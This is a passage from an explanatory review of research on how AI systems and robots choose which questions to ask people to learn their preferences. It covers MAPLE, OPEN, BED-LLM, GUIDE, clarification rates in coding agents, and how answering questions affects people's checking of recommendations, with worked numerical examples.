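6. The system updates its probabilities and returns to step 3, until it reaches a fixed number of queries.

An earlier version of the paper also suggested that Mahmud and colleagues' system could show its current predictions with each query and let the person decide when to stop. The published version has only the fixed limit.

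The update in step 6 multiplies two factors:

$$P(\omega \mid F_b, F_l) \propto P(F_b \mid \omega)\, P(\omega \mid F_l)$$

*F*_b stands for the person's choices so far, and the Bradley–Terry model gives their probability under each set of weights *ω*. *F*_l stands for everything the person has said. If the language model returned the sets of weights *ω*₁ to *ω*ₙ, the second factor is

$$P(\omega \mid F_l) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta_l \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{distance}(\omega, \omega_i)\Big)$$

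Weights close to the language model's answers start out more likely, and *β*_l sets how much more likely. Suppose the model reads "safe and scenic, moderate on speed" three times and returns weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With *β*_l at 10, the second set is 1.6 times as likely as either of the others, and over 600 times as likely as a set with 0.8 on speed. If the planner considers only the three sets that the model returned, their starting probabilities are 28%, 44% and 28%. If the traveller then picks Route 2 over Route 1 and *β* is 5, the probabilities become 23%, 45% and 32%.

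The formula can't represent a belief that the traveller cares mostly about safety or mostly about scenery, but not equally about both. If half of the language model's answers were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other half 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the formula would make the compromise of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 as likely as either. The alternative, in which the language model returns a range for each weight, did worse in both of Mahmud and colleagues' test environments.

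MAPLE's update also treats choices and explanations as independent evidence once the weights are known. But a traveller who misreads a map may pick the wrong road and explain that it looked safer. The choice and the explanation then come from the same mistake, and the update counts that mistake twice.

### How much the language helped

The first test environment uses real road networks from OpenStreetMap, a free map database. Mahmud and colleagues wrote two sets of 50 instructions, each instruction paired with known preference weights. The "Clear" instructions list the concepts and how much each one matters. The "Natural" ones express the same preferences indirectly through everyday talk, such as a plan to take the family for a weekend drive in the countryside. A program simulates the user by choosing between routes according to the true weights, with a 20% chance each time of mentioning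 whether the car is petrol, electric or autonomous.

In the second environment, HomeGrid, a simulated robot does chores on a grid. HomeGrid has five concepts, such as staying away from walls and not leaving bottles on the floor. Here the simulated user explains each choice by naming the concept that mattered most.

The baseline, B-REX, uses the same Bradley–Terry model but learns only from choices. The table gives results after five comparisons, using the "Natural" instructions. Accuracy is the share of new choices predicted correctly. Extra cost is how much worse the resulting behaviour is than the best possible, judged by the user's true weights.

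| Language model | Routes: accuracy | Routes: extra cost | HomeGrid: accuracy | HomeGrid: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (B-REX)** | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |
| **GPT-4o** | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 86% | 0.26 | 87% | 1.00 |
| **Mistral Large 2** | 85% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.55 |

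On the routes, every language model cut the extra cost by about half or more. B-REX caught up in accuracy as the number of comparisons grew, so language helps most when the user answers only a few questions.

In HomeGrid, GPT-4o-mini predicted choices slightly better than B-REX but behaved far worse, because it had badly misread some of the instructions. A person's answers can in principle correct a bad starting guess, but five answers weren't enough here. All these models date from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

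Mahmud and colleagues conclude from these randomly chosen comparisons that language was "almost sufficient" to get the direction of the weights right. On the routes, the distance between the inferred direction and the true one hardly changed as more answers came in. B-REX, by contrast, was still far off in HomeGrid after 30 comparisons, so the instruction seems to have provided information that random comparisons are slow to reveal.

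The line could be flat because the language model's guess had the right direction, or because the guess counted for so much that the answers couldn't move it. Cosine distance, the measure used here, is 0 when two sets of weights have the same ratios. It can make important differences look small, so a guess that is "almost sufficient" may still lead the planner to choose the wrong route. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are only 0.11 away from weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, yet the first set favours Route 1 and the second favours Route 2.

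### The score that ranks MAPLE's questions

MAPLE can use any acquisition function. Mahmud and colleagues chose the variation ratio because it is easy to calculate and, in their view, highly effective. But the formula they give for it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\,1 - \max\big(P(A \succ B \mid \omega),\; P(B \succ A \mid \omega)\big)\,\big]$$

The printed formula calculates how unsure a traveller with each set of weights would be, then averages the results. The usual variation ratio averages the predictions over all the sets of weights before measuring the uncertainty. The order matters because a question is informative when different sets of weights predict different answers, and the printed formula ignores that disagreement.

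The effect is easy to see with the earlier example of four equally likely sets of weights and a traveller who is right 90% of the time:

| Query | Usual variation ratio | MAPLE's printed formula | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route 1 or Route 2** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| **Coast road or motorway** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| **With or without roadworks** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
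| **Two nearly identical roads** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The printed formula gives the same score to the best question and the useless one about roadworks, since any given traveller would be 90% reliable on both. It gives a clearly higher score to the pair of nearly identical roads, where the answer would reveal nothing. It measures only the traveller's own indifference, which expected information gain subtracts.

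The formula is the same in the earlier version and the one published at AAAI. It could still be an error in the write-up, and the software may compute the usual variation ratio. We can't tell from the published results which formula the software used, because both rank near-ties highly.

### Filtering out questions that people can't answer

A preference for near-ties is a particular problem for MAPLE, because its simulated user gives no answer when the two routes are too similar on the concepts with the highest weights. In the route environment, the simulated user could answer about 64% of randomly chosen queries, but only 43% of those that the acquisition function ranked first.

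The filter in step 4 is meant to fix this. The language model uses the person's earlier remarks about difficult questions to predict whether that person could answer the next one. Mahmud and colleagues tested several models on 500 queries and chose Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rejected 62% of the unanswerable queries (*Y*₀ = 0.62) and passed 72% of the answerable ones (*Y*₁ = 0.72). With the filter, the share of answerable queries rose from 43% to 58%.

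This agrees well with the paper's own formula. If *A* is the share of queries that the person can answer and the filter may look at up to *K* of them, the share after filtering should be

$$A\,Y_1 \cdot \frac{1 - r^K}{1 - r}, \qquad r = A(1 - Y_0 - Y_1) + Y_0$$

where *r* is the chance that the filter rejects a query. With *A* at 0.43 and *K* at 10, *r* is 0.474 and the result is 0.588, or 59%. The reasoning is simple. Out of 100 highly ranked queries, the user can answer 43 and can't answer 57. The filter passes 31 of the first group and 22 of the second, so about 31 of the 53 that get through are answerable.

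Mahmud and colleagues had first put the 64% for random queries into the formula, which gives a prediction of 77%. That calculation assumes that highly ranked queries are no harder to answer than others, but in the experiment they were harder. Even with the filter, MAPLE's questions were answerable less often than random ones, so the filter offset most, but not all, of the drop caused by the ranking.

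A filter helps only if it is accurate enough that *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ add up to more than 1. For Mistral-7B, the model behind most of the other results, the sum was 0.95 on the routes. GPT-4o was a strict filter, rejecting 84% of unanswerable queries but passing only 43% of answerable ones. By the formula, it would have raised the answerable share to 64%, more than Gemini did, but it would also have thrown away many of the best questions. A second formula in the paper gives the chance of asking the highest-ranked question that the person can answer. That chance is 43% with no filter, 48% with Gemini and 35% with GPT-4o.

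Over 30 queries on the routes, the filter would increase the number of answers from about 13 to 17. MAPLE with the filter was the most accurate system there by a clear margin, ahead of MAPLE without it and a version of B-REX that also chose its queries. In HomeGrid, users could answer only about 20% of the highly ranked queries, and the filter added one to three answers per 30 queries, with a modest gain in accuracy.

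In these experiments, Mahmud and colleagues compare results with and without language, and with and without a filter, but they never compare chosen queries with random ones in the same system. That comparison matters for the criticism in *MAPLE*. Random queries would have been easier to answer, and it is unclear whether the chosen ones were informative enough to make up for that.

MAPLE also assumes that its list of concepts is adequate and that it can measure each concept for every route. Real people may find a question hard for reasons other than near-ties, such as not knowing what regenerative braking is.

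### OPEN and its human participants

Handa and colleagues tested their system, OPEN, on people. It divides the work in a similar way but starts from a description of the subject, such as choosing news articles, instead of an instruction. From that description alone, GPT-4 lists ten features that readers might care about, in order of importance. One might be whether an article discusses science.

The probabilistic model starts by assuming that a reader is as likely to dislike each feature as to like it. GPT-4's ordering of the features determines only how strong those likes and dislikes might be, with stronger ones allowed for features nearer the top. OPEN therefore uses the language model to estimate what matters to people in general, whereas MAPLE also uses it to estimate what the individual reader wants.

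OPEN tracks a reader's preferences with a particle filter. It creates many imaginary readers, each with a weight for every feature, and adjusts how much each one counts after every answer. Suppose one imaginary reader has a weight of 1 for science, another has −1, and they are otherwise the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model with *β* at 1, the first would choose a science article over a neutral one 73% of the time, and the second 27%. If the real reader chooses the science article, the first imaginary reader counts 2.7 times as much as the second. OPEN then fits a bell curve to the adjusted set and draws a new set of imaginary readers from it.

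Each option in a query has two of the ten features. There are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options, few enough to calculate the expected information gain of every pair. GPT-4 then words the pair with the highest gain as a question and makes up an example article for each option.

Each version of the experiment had about 40 participants (39 to 48). They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. As in Li and colleagues' study, early gains in accuracy count more toward the score.

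When OPEN's probabilistic model made the predictions, OPEN's questions led to better results than pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote itself. This is direct evidence from human participants that a selection rule can choose better comparisons than a prompted model. Wording also mattered, since results were significantly worse when participants saw the raw list of features instead of GPT-4's question, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

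The results are less favourable to the rule when open-ended questions are included. When GPT-4 makes the predictions, its open-ended questions "far outperform" both OPEN's comparisons and GPT-4's own comparisons. The complete OPEN system still performs best overall, because its probabilistic model makes much better use of a set of comparisons than GPT-4 does. But that model can't take free-form answers as input, so it couldn't be tested with the open-ended questions. The study therefore supports using a formula to choose comparisons if a system has to ask them, but it doesn't show that a system should ask comparisons rather than open-ended questions.

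The scoring may also overstate how well OPEN predicts, because it measures improvement over each system's own starting accuracy. OPEN's model starts with no information about which features the reader likes, so its first predictions should be close to guessing. GPT-4 can probably start somewhat higher by favouring popular articles, which leaves it less room to improve. This doesn't affect the comparison between two kinds of question when the predictor is the same.

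Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten features by importance. Predictions from the rankings were worse than those from OPEN's learned weights. A ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than another, which a series of choices can reveal.

OPEN assumes that ten yes-or-no features cover the subject, and the list stays fixed during the conversation. If a reader cares about writing quality and GPT-4 didn't list it, no comparison will include it.

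### Doing without a list of features

A system can avoid this limit by assigning probabilities to complete possibilities instead of weights. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) does this for online shopping. Each of its 150 tasks has ten similar products, such as ten phone cases, and a customer who wants one of them. GPT-4 suggests several yes-or-no questions and predicts the answer for every product. The system then asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty about which product the customer wants.

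In the paper's example with six phone cases, GPT-4 without this help asks two questions about other features, then asks whether the case is blue, then green, then red. It uses five questions where three would do. In the experiments, the system found the right product more often after three questions than plain prompting did after four. It also did better after three questions than ReAct, a form of prompting in which the model reasons before it asks, did after four.

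Little information was left to gain by the fourth question, because ten equally likely products amount to 3.3 bits of uncertainty and each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit.

The method assumes that the product a customer wants completely determines their answers. If the customer gives even one answer that GPT-4 didn't predict for that product, the product's probability drops to zero and stays there. This was unlikely in the experiment because GPT-4 also simulated the customer, using the same prompt that the system used to predict answers. Real customers would disagree with those predictions much more often. The system also needs the complete list of products in advance.

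*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) removed both restrictions. Its system has no list of possibilities. In the game of 20 Questions, where the player identifies something from yes-or-no answers, the language model first writes about 15 guesses that fit the answers so far, and then 15 candidate questions. For each question and each guess, the model gives a probability for every possible answer. The system uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain.

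Allowing for uncertain answers keeps the system from wasting questions. For example, someone's answer about their favourite ice cream is unpredictable but reveals nothing about their taste in films.

The language model's guesses also need to be checked against earlier answers. In one game, the answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini still suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. Choudhury and colleagues therefore have the model estimate how probable each earlier answer would be if a guess were correct, and discard the guess if any of these probabilities is below 20%. They weight the remaining guesses equally because the model's own probabilities tend to concentrate on a few famous names.

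The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 questions, with 100 targets in each category.

| How the system chooses questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model writes one question** | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| **The model reasons, then writes one question** | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| **The model picks from the candidates** | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| **Most even split of the guesses** | 83% | 63% | 40% |
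| **Expected information gain** | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| **Expected information gain, unchecked guesses** | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across six language models, the full method beat plain prompting by 37.4 percentage points on average. The third row suggests that an explicit rule is valuable. There, the model only had to pick the most informative question from the same candidates the full method used, but it did much worse than the formula.

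In the last row, where the guesses were unchecked, the formula did worse than plain prompting on animals and things because it chose questions to separate possibilities that the answers had already ruled out. The checks also improve the final guess, so not all of the difference comes from better questions. With some of the other models, even the unchecked version beat prompting.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested their method on film preferences. They had a language model turn the film ratings of 200 real people into a paragraph about each person's tastes. Another model used that paragraph to answer five multiple-choice questions and rate ten recommended films. The full method earned higher ratings than prompting, but its lead was smaller than in 20 Questions. A version that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were did no better than prompting.

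The benefit was clearest when the model asking the questions and the model answering them came from different families. This is encouraging because a real user will also differ from the model that predicts their answers. But the users were language models, and the method assumes that a handful of written profiles (the system aimed for at least five) covers the range of tastes a person might have. If no profile resembles the user, the question that best distinguishes the profiles may be a poor one to ask.

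With Qwen2.5-72B, these calculations brought the full method's running time to about two and a half hours for the 100 animals, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. Some researchers have returned to training because the work is divided unevenly between the preparation and the conversation. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learns to imitate a probabilistic system that chooses its queries by information gain. On a film task, training moved its recommendation from the middle of the ranking to about the top tenth. Models that learned from well-chosen queries consistently beat those that learned from random ones, so the rule was worth imitating. But the skill didn't carry over to an unfamiliar type of task.

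### Comparing different kinds of question

MAPLE and OPEN choose among comparisons, although OPEN's results suggest that open-ended questions can be more useful. In *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), the selection rule also chooses the kind of question. The system recommends investment portfolios. It can ask an investor to compare two portfolios, say which of two aims matters more, or confirm a firm rule, such as a maximum level of risk. It can also accept free text. If an investor writes that they love volatility, a language model scores what this implies for each aim, and the system treats the scores as evidence alongside the investor's choices.

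GUIDE compares these different questions by calculating how much each is likely to reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. This addresses an objection to ordinary information gain, which rewards learning exact weights even when they make no difference to the decision. If every plausible set of weights puts the portfolios in the same order, no further question can reduce uncertainty about the ranking.

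The calculation needed several corrections in practice. It repeatedly predicted large gains from some kinds of question that didn't produce them, so Tiwari and colleagues lower the score of any kind that has recently produced less than predicted. They set the size of this and other corrections by hand.

GUIDE also relies less on the language model for its starting point. The developers define the first set of aims, and a program looks for patterns in a national survey of investors, such as older people having shorter time horizons. A developer can edit or reject each pattern before the system uses it. The language model proposes further aims during an opening "discovery" phase, but the system accepts an aim only if it corresponds to measurable features of the portfolios.

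Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, with 50 runs each and a choice of 75 portfolios. The table shows average regret, or how much worse the recommended portfolio is than the best one for that investor. PEBOL, an earlier system, asks yes-or-no questions and estimates each portfolio's value directly.

| System | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OPEN** | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
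| **PEBOL** | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| **GUIDE, comparisons only, no survey or discovery** | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| **GUIDE, comparisons only, with survey** | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| **GUIDE, comparisons only, with survey and discovery** | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| **Full GUIDE** | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

The extra kinds of question made almost no difference over the first five turns, and by the end the full system had three times the regret of the version that asked only comparisons. Tiwari and colleagues think some late questions looked informative but disturbed an estimate that was already good. They argue that GUIDE's stopping rule would normally end the conversation before this happened. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that using more kinds of question helps in itself.

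Adding the survey data alone also made no difference. Regret fell sharply only with the addition of the discovery phase, in which the system finds out what the investor cares about before it starts to refine the weights. This was the biggest improvement in the table, but every version with discovery also included the survey, so we can't tell whether the survey contributed anything.

GUIDE's lead over OPEN is less informative than it looks because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Each investor also began with an opening message, which OPEN has no step for using. Compared with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini given plain prompts, GUIDE reached its lowest regret faster for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the other three. A strong prompted model was therefore harder to beat than the older systems with explicit rules.

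The simulated investors also suited GUIDE because each had a hidden preference function that was a weighted sum of portfolio features, much like the one GUIDE assumes. A real investor might want income only once their savings pass a certain level, or change their mind after seeing a portfolio that lost money last year. No published test of the system has yet involved human investors.

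## Do well-chosen questions save people effort?

Most tests of querying strategies count questions, but Mahmud and colleagues' criticism is about the burden on people. A count measures that burden only if every question takes about the same effort to answer. A traveller can say at once whether they prefer a coast road they drive every summer to the motorway, but may need a minute with a map to compare two unfamiliar routes. They are also more likely to choose wrongly between the unfamiliar routes, and the planner then needs more questions to correct the mistake.

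### Bits per minute

If the traveller answers correctly 90% of the time, the choice between Routes 1 and 2 yields 0.53 bits and the choice between the coast road and the motorway yields 0.41. Suppose the first choice takes 60 seconds to answer and the second takes 20. The last row of the table assumes that the unfamiliar routes also lower the traveller's accuracy to 75%.

| Query | Bits | Seconds | Bits per minute |
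|---|---|---|---|
| **Coast road or motorway, right 90% of the time** | 0.41 | 20 | 1.2 |
| **Route 1 or Route 2, right 90% of the time** | 0.53 | 60 | 0.5 |
| **Route 1 or Route 2, right 75% of the time** | 0.19 | 60 | 0.2 |

A rule that maximises bits per question asks about Routes 1 and 2, although the other query yields more than twice as many bits per minute. If the planner also assumes that answers are 90% accurate when they are really 75% accurate, the answer "Route 2" will leave it 90% sure that the traveller puts scenery ahead of safety, when it should be 75% sure.

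The stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues can account for answering time in its penalty for each query. If answers to both queries are 90% accurate, asking about Routes 1 and 2 yields 0.12 bits more but takes 40 seconds longer, so the quicker query is better if a minute of the traveller's time is worth more than about 0.18 bits.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Expected information gain somewhat favours easy questions, because it subtracts the person's own indecision. Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference. They recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 comparisons in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, without knowing which method had chosen each one.

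People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart. The easier questions also led to faster learning, since people preferred the behaviour that the system had learned from them in the two simulated tasks.

The people in this study never answered randomly chosen questions. In simulations that did include random questions, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection. The study is good evidence that one formula is easier on people than another, but it doesn't show that using a formula is much easier on them than asking questions at random. A poor formula can make things worse, as it did in MAPLE, which needed a filter because its highest-ranked comparisons were so often unanswerable.

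Another way to make questions easier is to let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a number *δ*, the smallest difference that a person notices. If *R* is a trajectory's score, the probabilities are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

When *δ* is 1 and the two options are identical, the person says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If one option scores 3 points higher, they pick it 88% of the time and say "about equal" 10% of the time. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they could say "about equal".

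Bıyık and colleagues also tried a penalty that is smaller for pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others, assuming that such pairs are easier to interpret. Favouring these pairs can conflict with learning about trade-offs. The roadworks question, for example, is very easy but provides no information. To find out how much safety the traveller would give up for scenery, the planner has to offer two roads that differ in both.

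### Asking about what was badly taught

A system usually has some evidence about a person before it asks anything, and that evidence can be misleading. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. The person takes care to avoid a laptop but gives little attention to how close the mug comes to people. A robot that treats these demonstrations as an accurate record of the person's preferences will conclude that passing close to people is fine.

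The robot then has to use its first questions to correct its wrong conclusion. Suppose it gives that conclusion a probability of 90%, and each answer triples the odds of the right one. After two answers, the robot considers both equally likely, as it would have with no demonstrations or questions.

Merker and colleagues try to avoid this waste by sorting the features before the first question. A method from their earlier work uses variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the person taught badly. A language model, GPT-5.2, judges ten times whether each feature matters to the task, and the majority decides. The system then adjusts its starting probabilities, known as the prior:

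- For well-taught features, such as distance from the laptop, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
- For badly taught features, such as distance from people, it discards what the demonstrations showed and treats the weight as unknown.
- For irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple on the table, it assumes a weight near zero, more firmly when the language model's ten votes agree.

The acquisition function is ordinary expected information gain. It now favours pairs of movements that differ on the badly taught features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about those features.

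Each question can also come with an explanation, such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and a request to focus on that feature. The system then reads the answer as if the person had ignored everything else. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means giving each feature *l* its own reliability *β*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)}}{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)} + e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(B)}}$$

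Here *w* is a feature's weight and *φ* is the feature's value for the trajectory. When there is an explanation, *β* is zero for every feature it doesn't name.

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in two scenes, one where a robot carried coffee and one where it carried a sharp utensil near a stove. They tried 20 combinations of one or two badly taught features and measured the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest. On average, the adjusted prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The paper's headline gain of 30.8% is the largest gap in any combination, and it occurred after four questions in the stove scene.

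The explanations were less reliable in simulation. When one feature had been badly taught, they helped at first, but the learned behaviour got worse with more questions. The robot learned a lot about the feature in the explanation but nothing about how to balance it against the others. Adding explanations to the standard method made it worse in both scenes.

Twelve people then tried four versions of the system in the coffee scene, answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks with each version. The adjusted prior and the explanations each clearly improved the learned rewards, by similar amounts, and the combination did best. The table shows how participants experienced the four versions. Workload is the average of six ratings from 0 to 100 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

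| Version | Workload | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard prior** | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| **Adjusted prior** | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| **Standard prior with explanations** | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| **Adjusted prior with explanations** | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Better-aimed questions taught the robot more but didn't feel any easier to answer. Only the explanations reduced the workload. The adjusted prior could still save people effort by letting the system stop asking sooner, but the study didn't measure this because everyone answered the same number of questions.

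The differences in rank could easily be due to chance. Some participants liked having a cue, but one wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature over the others. The system's task was also easier than it would be in real use. The "badly taught" demonstrations came from a simulation, the researchers told participants which four goals to pursue, and the system had the correct list of badly taught features. In the simulations, the system had to work out that list itself, and its mistakes sometimes made it lose correct information from the demonstrations.

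Merker and colleagues also compared the two versions with explanations to an earlier study, in which 12 other people corrected a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was rated far less physically demanding, at 3.8 against 31.7. Without the physical demand item, workload was 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for moving the arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering questions therefore saved people physical effort, but there is little sign that it saved them much mental effort. In the GATE and CLIPR studies, though, participants generally found questions no more demanding than the alternatives, and often less so.

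An instruction could serve as evidence in place of demonstrations. "Safe and scenic, moderate on speed" gives good evidence that speed matters less than the other two, but almost none about whether safety matters more than scenery. A planner could accept that speed matters less, treat the balance between safety and scenery as unknown, and tell the traveller which trade-off it is asking about. Merker and colleagues' formulas allow for evidence in words, but their experiments used only demonstrations.

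### Saying how a movement should change

In Yang and colleagues' method, the person watches one movement and says how it should change, instead of comparing two. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this method with a rule for choosing which movement to show.

The system again chooses what to ask by expected information gain, but the possible answers are now sentences. It assumes that people tend to ask for changes that would bring the movement closer to their ideal. It looks for a movement where each candidate preference confidently predicts a request, and different candidates predict different requests. If every candidate would lead the person to say "slow down", the robot learns nothing from hearing it.

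In Yang and colleagues' study with a real robot, answers in words took less time than comparisons, even though people had to type them. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, and only one was satisfied with that of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient. People evidently judge convenience by more than time, and pressing a button is easier than writing a sentence.

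Hirota and colleagues had another ten people give feedback in words on both chosen and random robot movements. Their survey scores were 8.31% higher on average with the chosen movements. They also rated the behaviour the robot learned from those movements somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The test was unlikely to find a large benefit because there were only 32 movements to choose from and each version showed 20. If neither version repeated a movement, two random selections of 20 would share 12 or 13 movements on average. In simulations with hundreds of movements, choosing which ones to show did speed up learning. But for the people in these studies, switching from comparisons to words brought a larger and more certain improvement than the selection rule did.

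### When guessing wins

The easiest question to answer is one that the system never asks. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, work out when an assistant should ask and when it should guess. In their model, a person has *n* yes-or-no preferences. There are two types of people with opposite tastes, such as budget and luxury travellers, but any single preference has a probability *p* of being an exception to the person's type. The assistant knows these proportions but not which type it is dealing with. It asks about *k* preferences, guesses the others and gets *B* of them wrong. The person's benefit is

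$$U = n - k - B$$

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. Suppose there are six preferences, both types are equally common and 10% of preferences are exceptions. Without questions, the assistant gets half of the preferences wrong, and the benefit is 3. If it asks about one, each of the other five has an 82% chance of matching the answer (0.9² + 0.1²). It then gets 0.9 wrong on average, and the benefit is 6 − 1 − 0.9 = 4.1. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

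| Situation | Benefit with no questions | Benefit with one question |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal groups, 10% exceptions** | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| **Equal groups, 30% exceptions** | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| **90% luxury travellers, 10% exceptions** | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Guessing works better than asking when one answer reveals little about the person's other preferences, as in the second row, or when most people want the same thing, as in the third. It also does better when there are few preferences to get right, because each answer can then improve fewer guesses.

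The average in the third row combines two groups with very different results. Without questions, luxury travellers get a benefit of 5.4 and budget travellers get 0.6. If the assistant asks one question and follows the answer, both groups average 4.1, which is 1.3 points less for the luxury travellers, who are the majority, and 3.5 more for the budget travellers. An assistant can therefore save effort on average by leaving people with unusual tastes to correct its mistakes.

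The value of a question can be harder to judge when preferences are real. Park and colleagues used a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and had a program predict which two each person liked best. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking four questions gave the highest average benefit, but asking one or two was no better than asking none.

An assistant that looked only one question ahead would have asked no questions. Looking one question ahead is guaranteed to be safe when the goal is to gain information, but that guarantee doesn't apply when the goal is to increase the number of correct guesses. When Park and colleagues gave more weight to the people who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

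Their model leaves out what the person can do after a bad guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes it. Its system, REVOIR, keeps several written guesses about what the user wants and simulates how the user would answer a question. It then estimates how much the answer would improve its final action, and asks only if that improvement is larger than a penalty for asking.

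On a set of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a version that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, users could easily correct an answer, and the system often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

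The same reasoning applies to the traveller. Suppose the planner's guess is wrong 40% of the time, and a question that would settle it takes 20 seconds. If the traveller sees the route before leaving and can reject it in five seconds, guessing takes two seconds of their time on average. If they notice the mistake only after losing half an hour on the road, the average loss is 12 minutes. Corrections take a lot of effort when mistakes are slow to notice or hard to reverse, but otherwise they can take less effort than answering questions.

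### How often deployed assistants ask

The best evidence from everyday use comes from coding agents, though it is inconsistent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor that wrote about the study, reports that on these complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

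*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found much less asking. It collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to the result in another 45.7%.

Cosmic's figures cover only the most complex tasks, which explains part of the gap. The studies also had different users, and both relied on language models to classify parts of the conversations. Neither set of figures measures whether the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

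Users objected in half of all turns, but this is limited evidence for asking more questions, because many of the objections had nothing to do with preferences. Baumann and colleagues include reports that the code failed, which no question about the user's wishes would have prevented. But users changed their goals in only 5% to 8% of sessions, so many of their corrections concerned things they had wanted all along, and an earlier question might have revealed some of them.

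Whether questions save effort also depends on what the agents ask about. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's stops concerned what the user wanted, with 35% offering a choice between approaches and 13% clarifying a vague request. Most of the others were for test results, passwords or permission. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines one project in which a person worked with coding agents to speed up low-level programs. Claude Code asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. That option may save the user time, but only because it ends the work.

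### Less checking after a question

Questions can also change how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Each person made three decisions, and in two of them the recommendation broke one of the stated requirements.

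In the smart-lock task, for example, someone had to install the lock within a week. The assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have somebody else do it. A faulty recommendation could match the user's answer and still miss the deadline.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake when it involved something the assistant had asked about, as in the smart-lock example, than when it involved another part of the decision.

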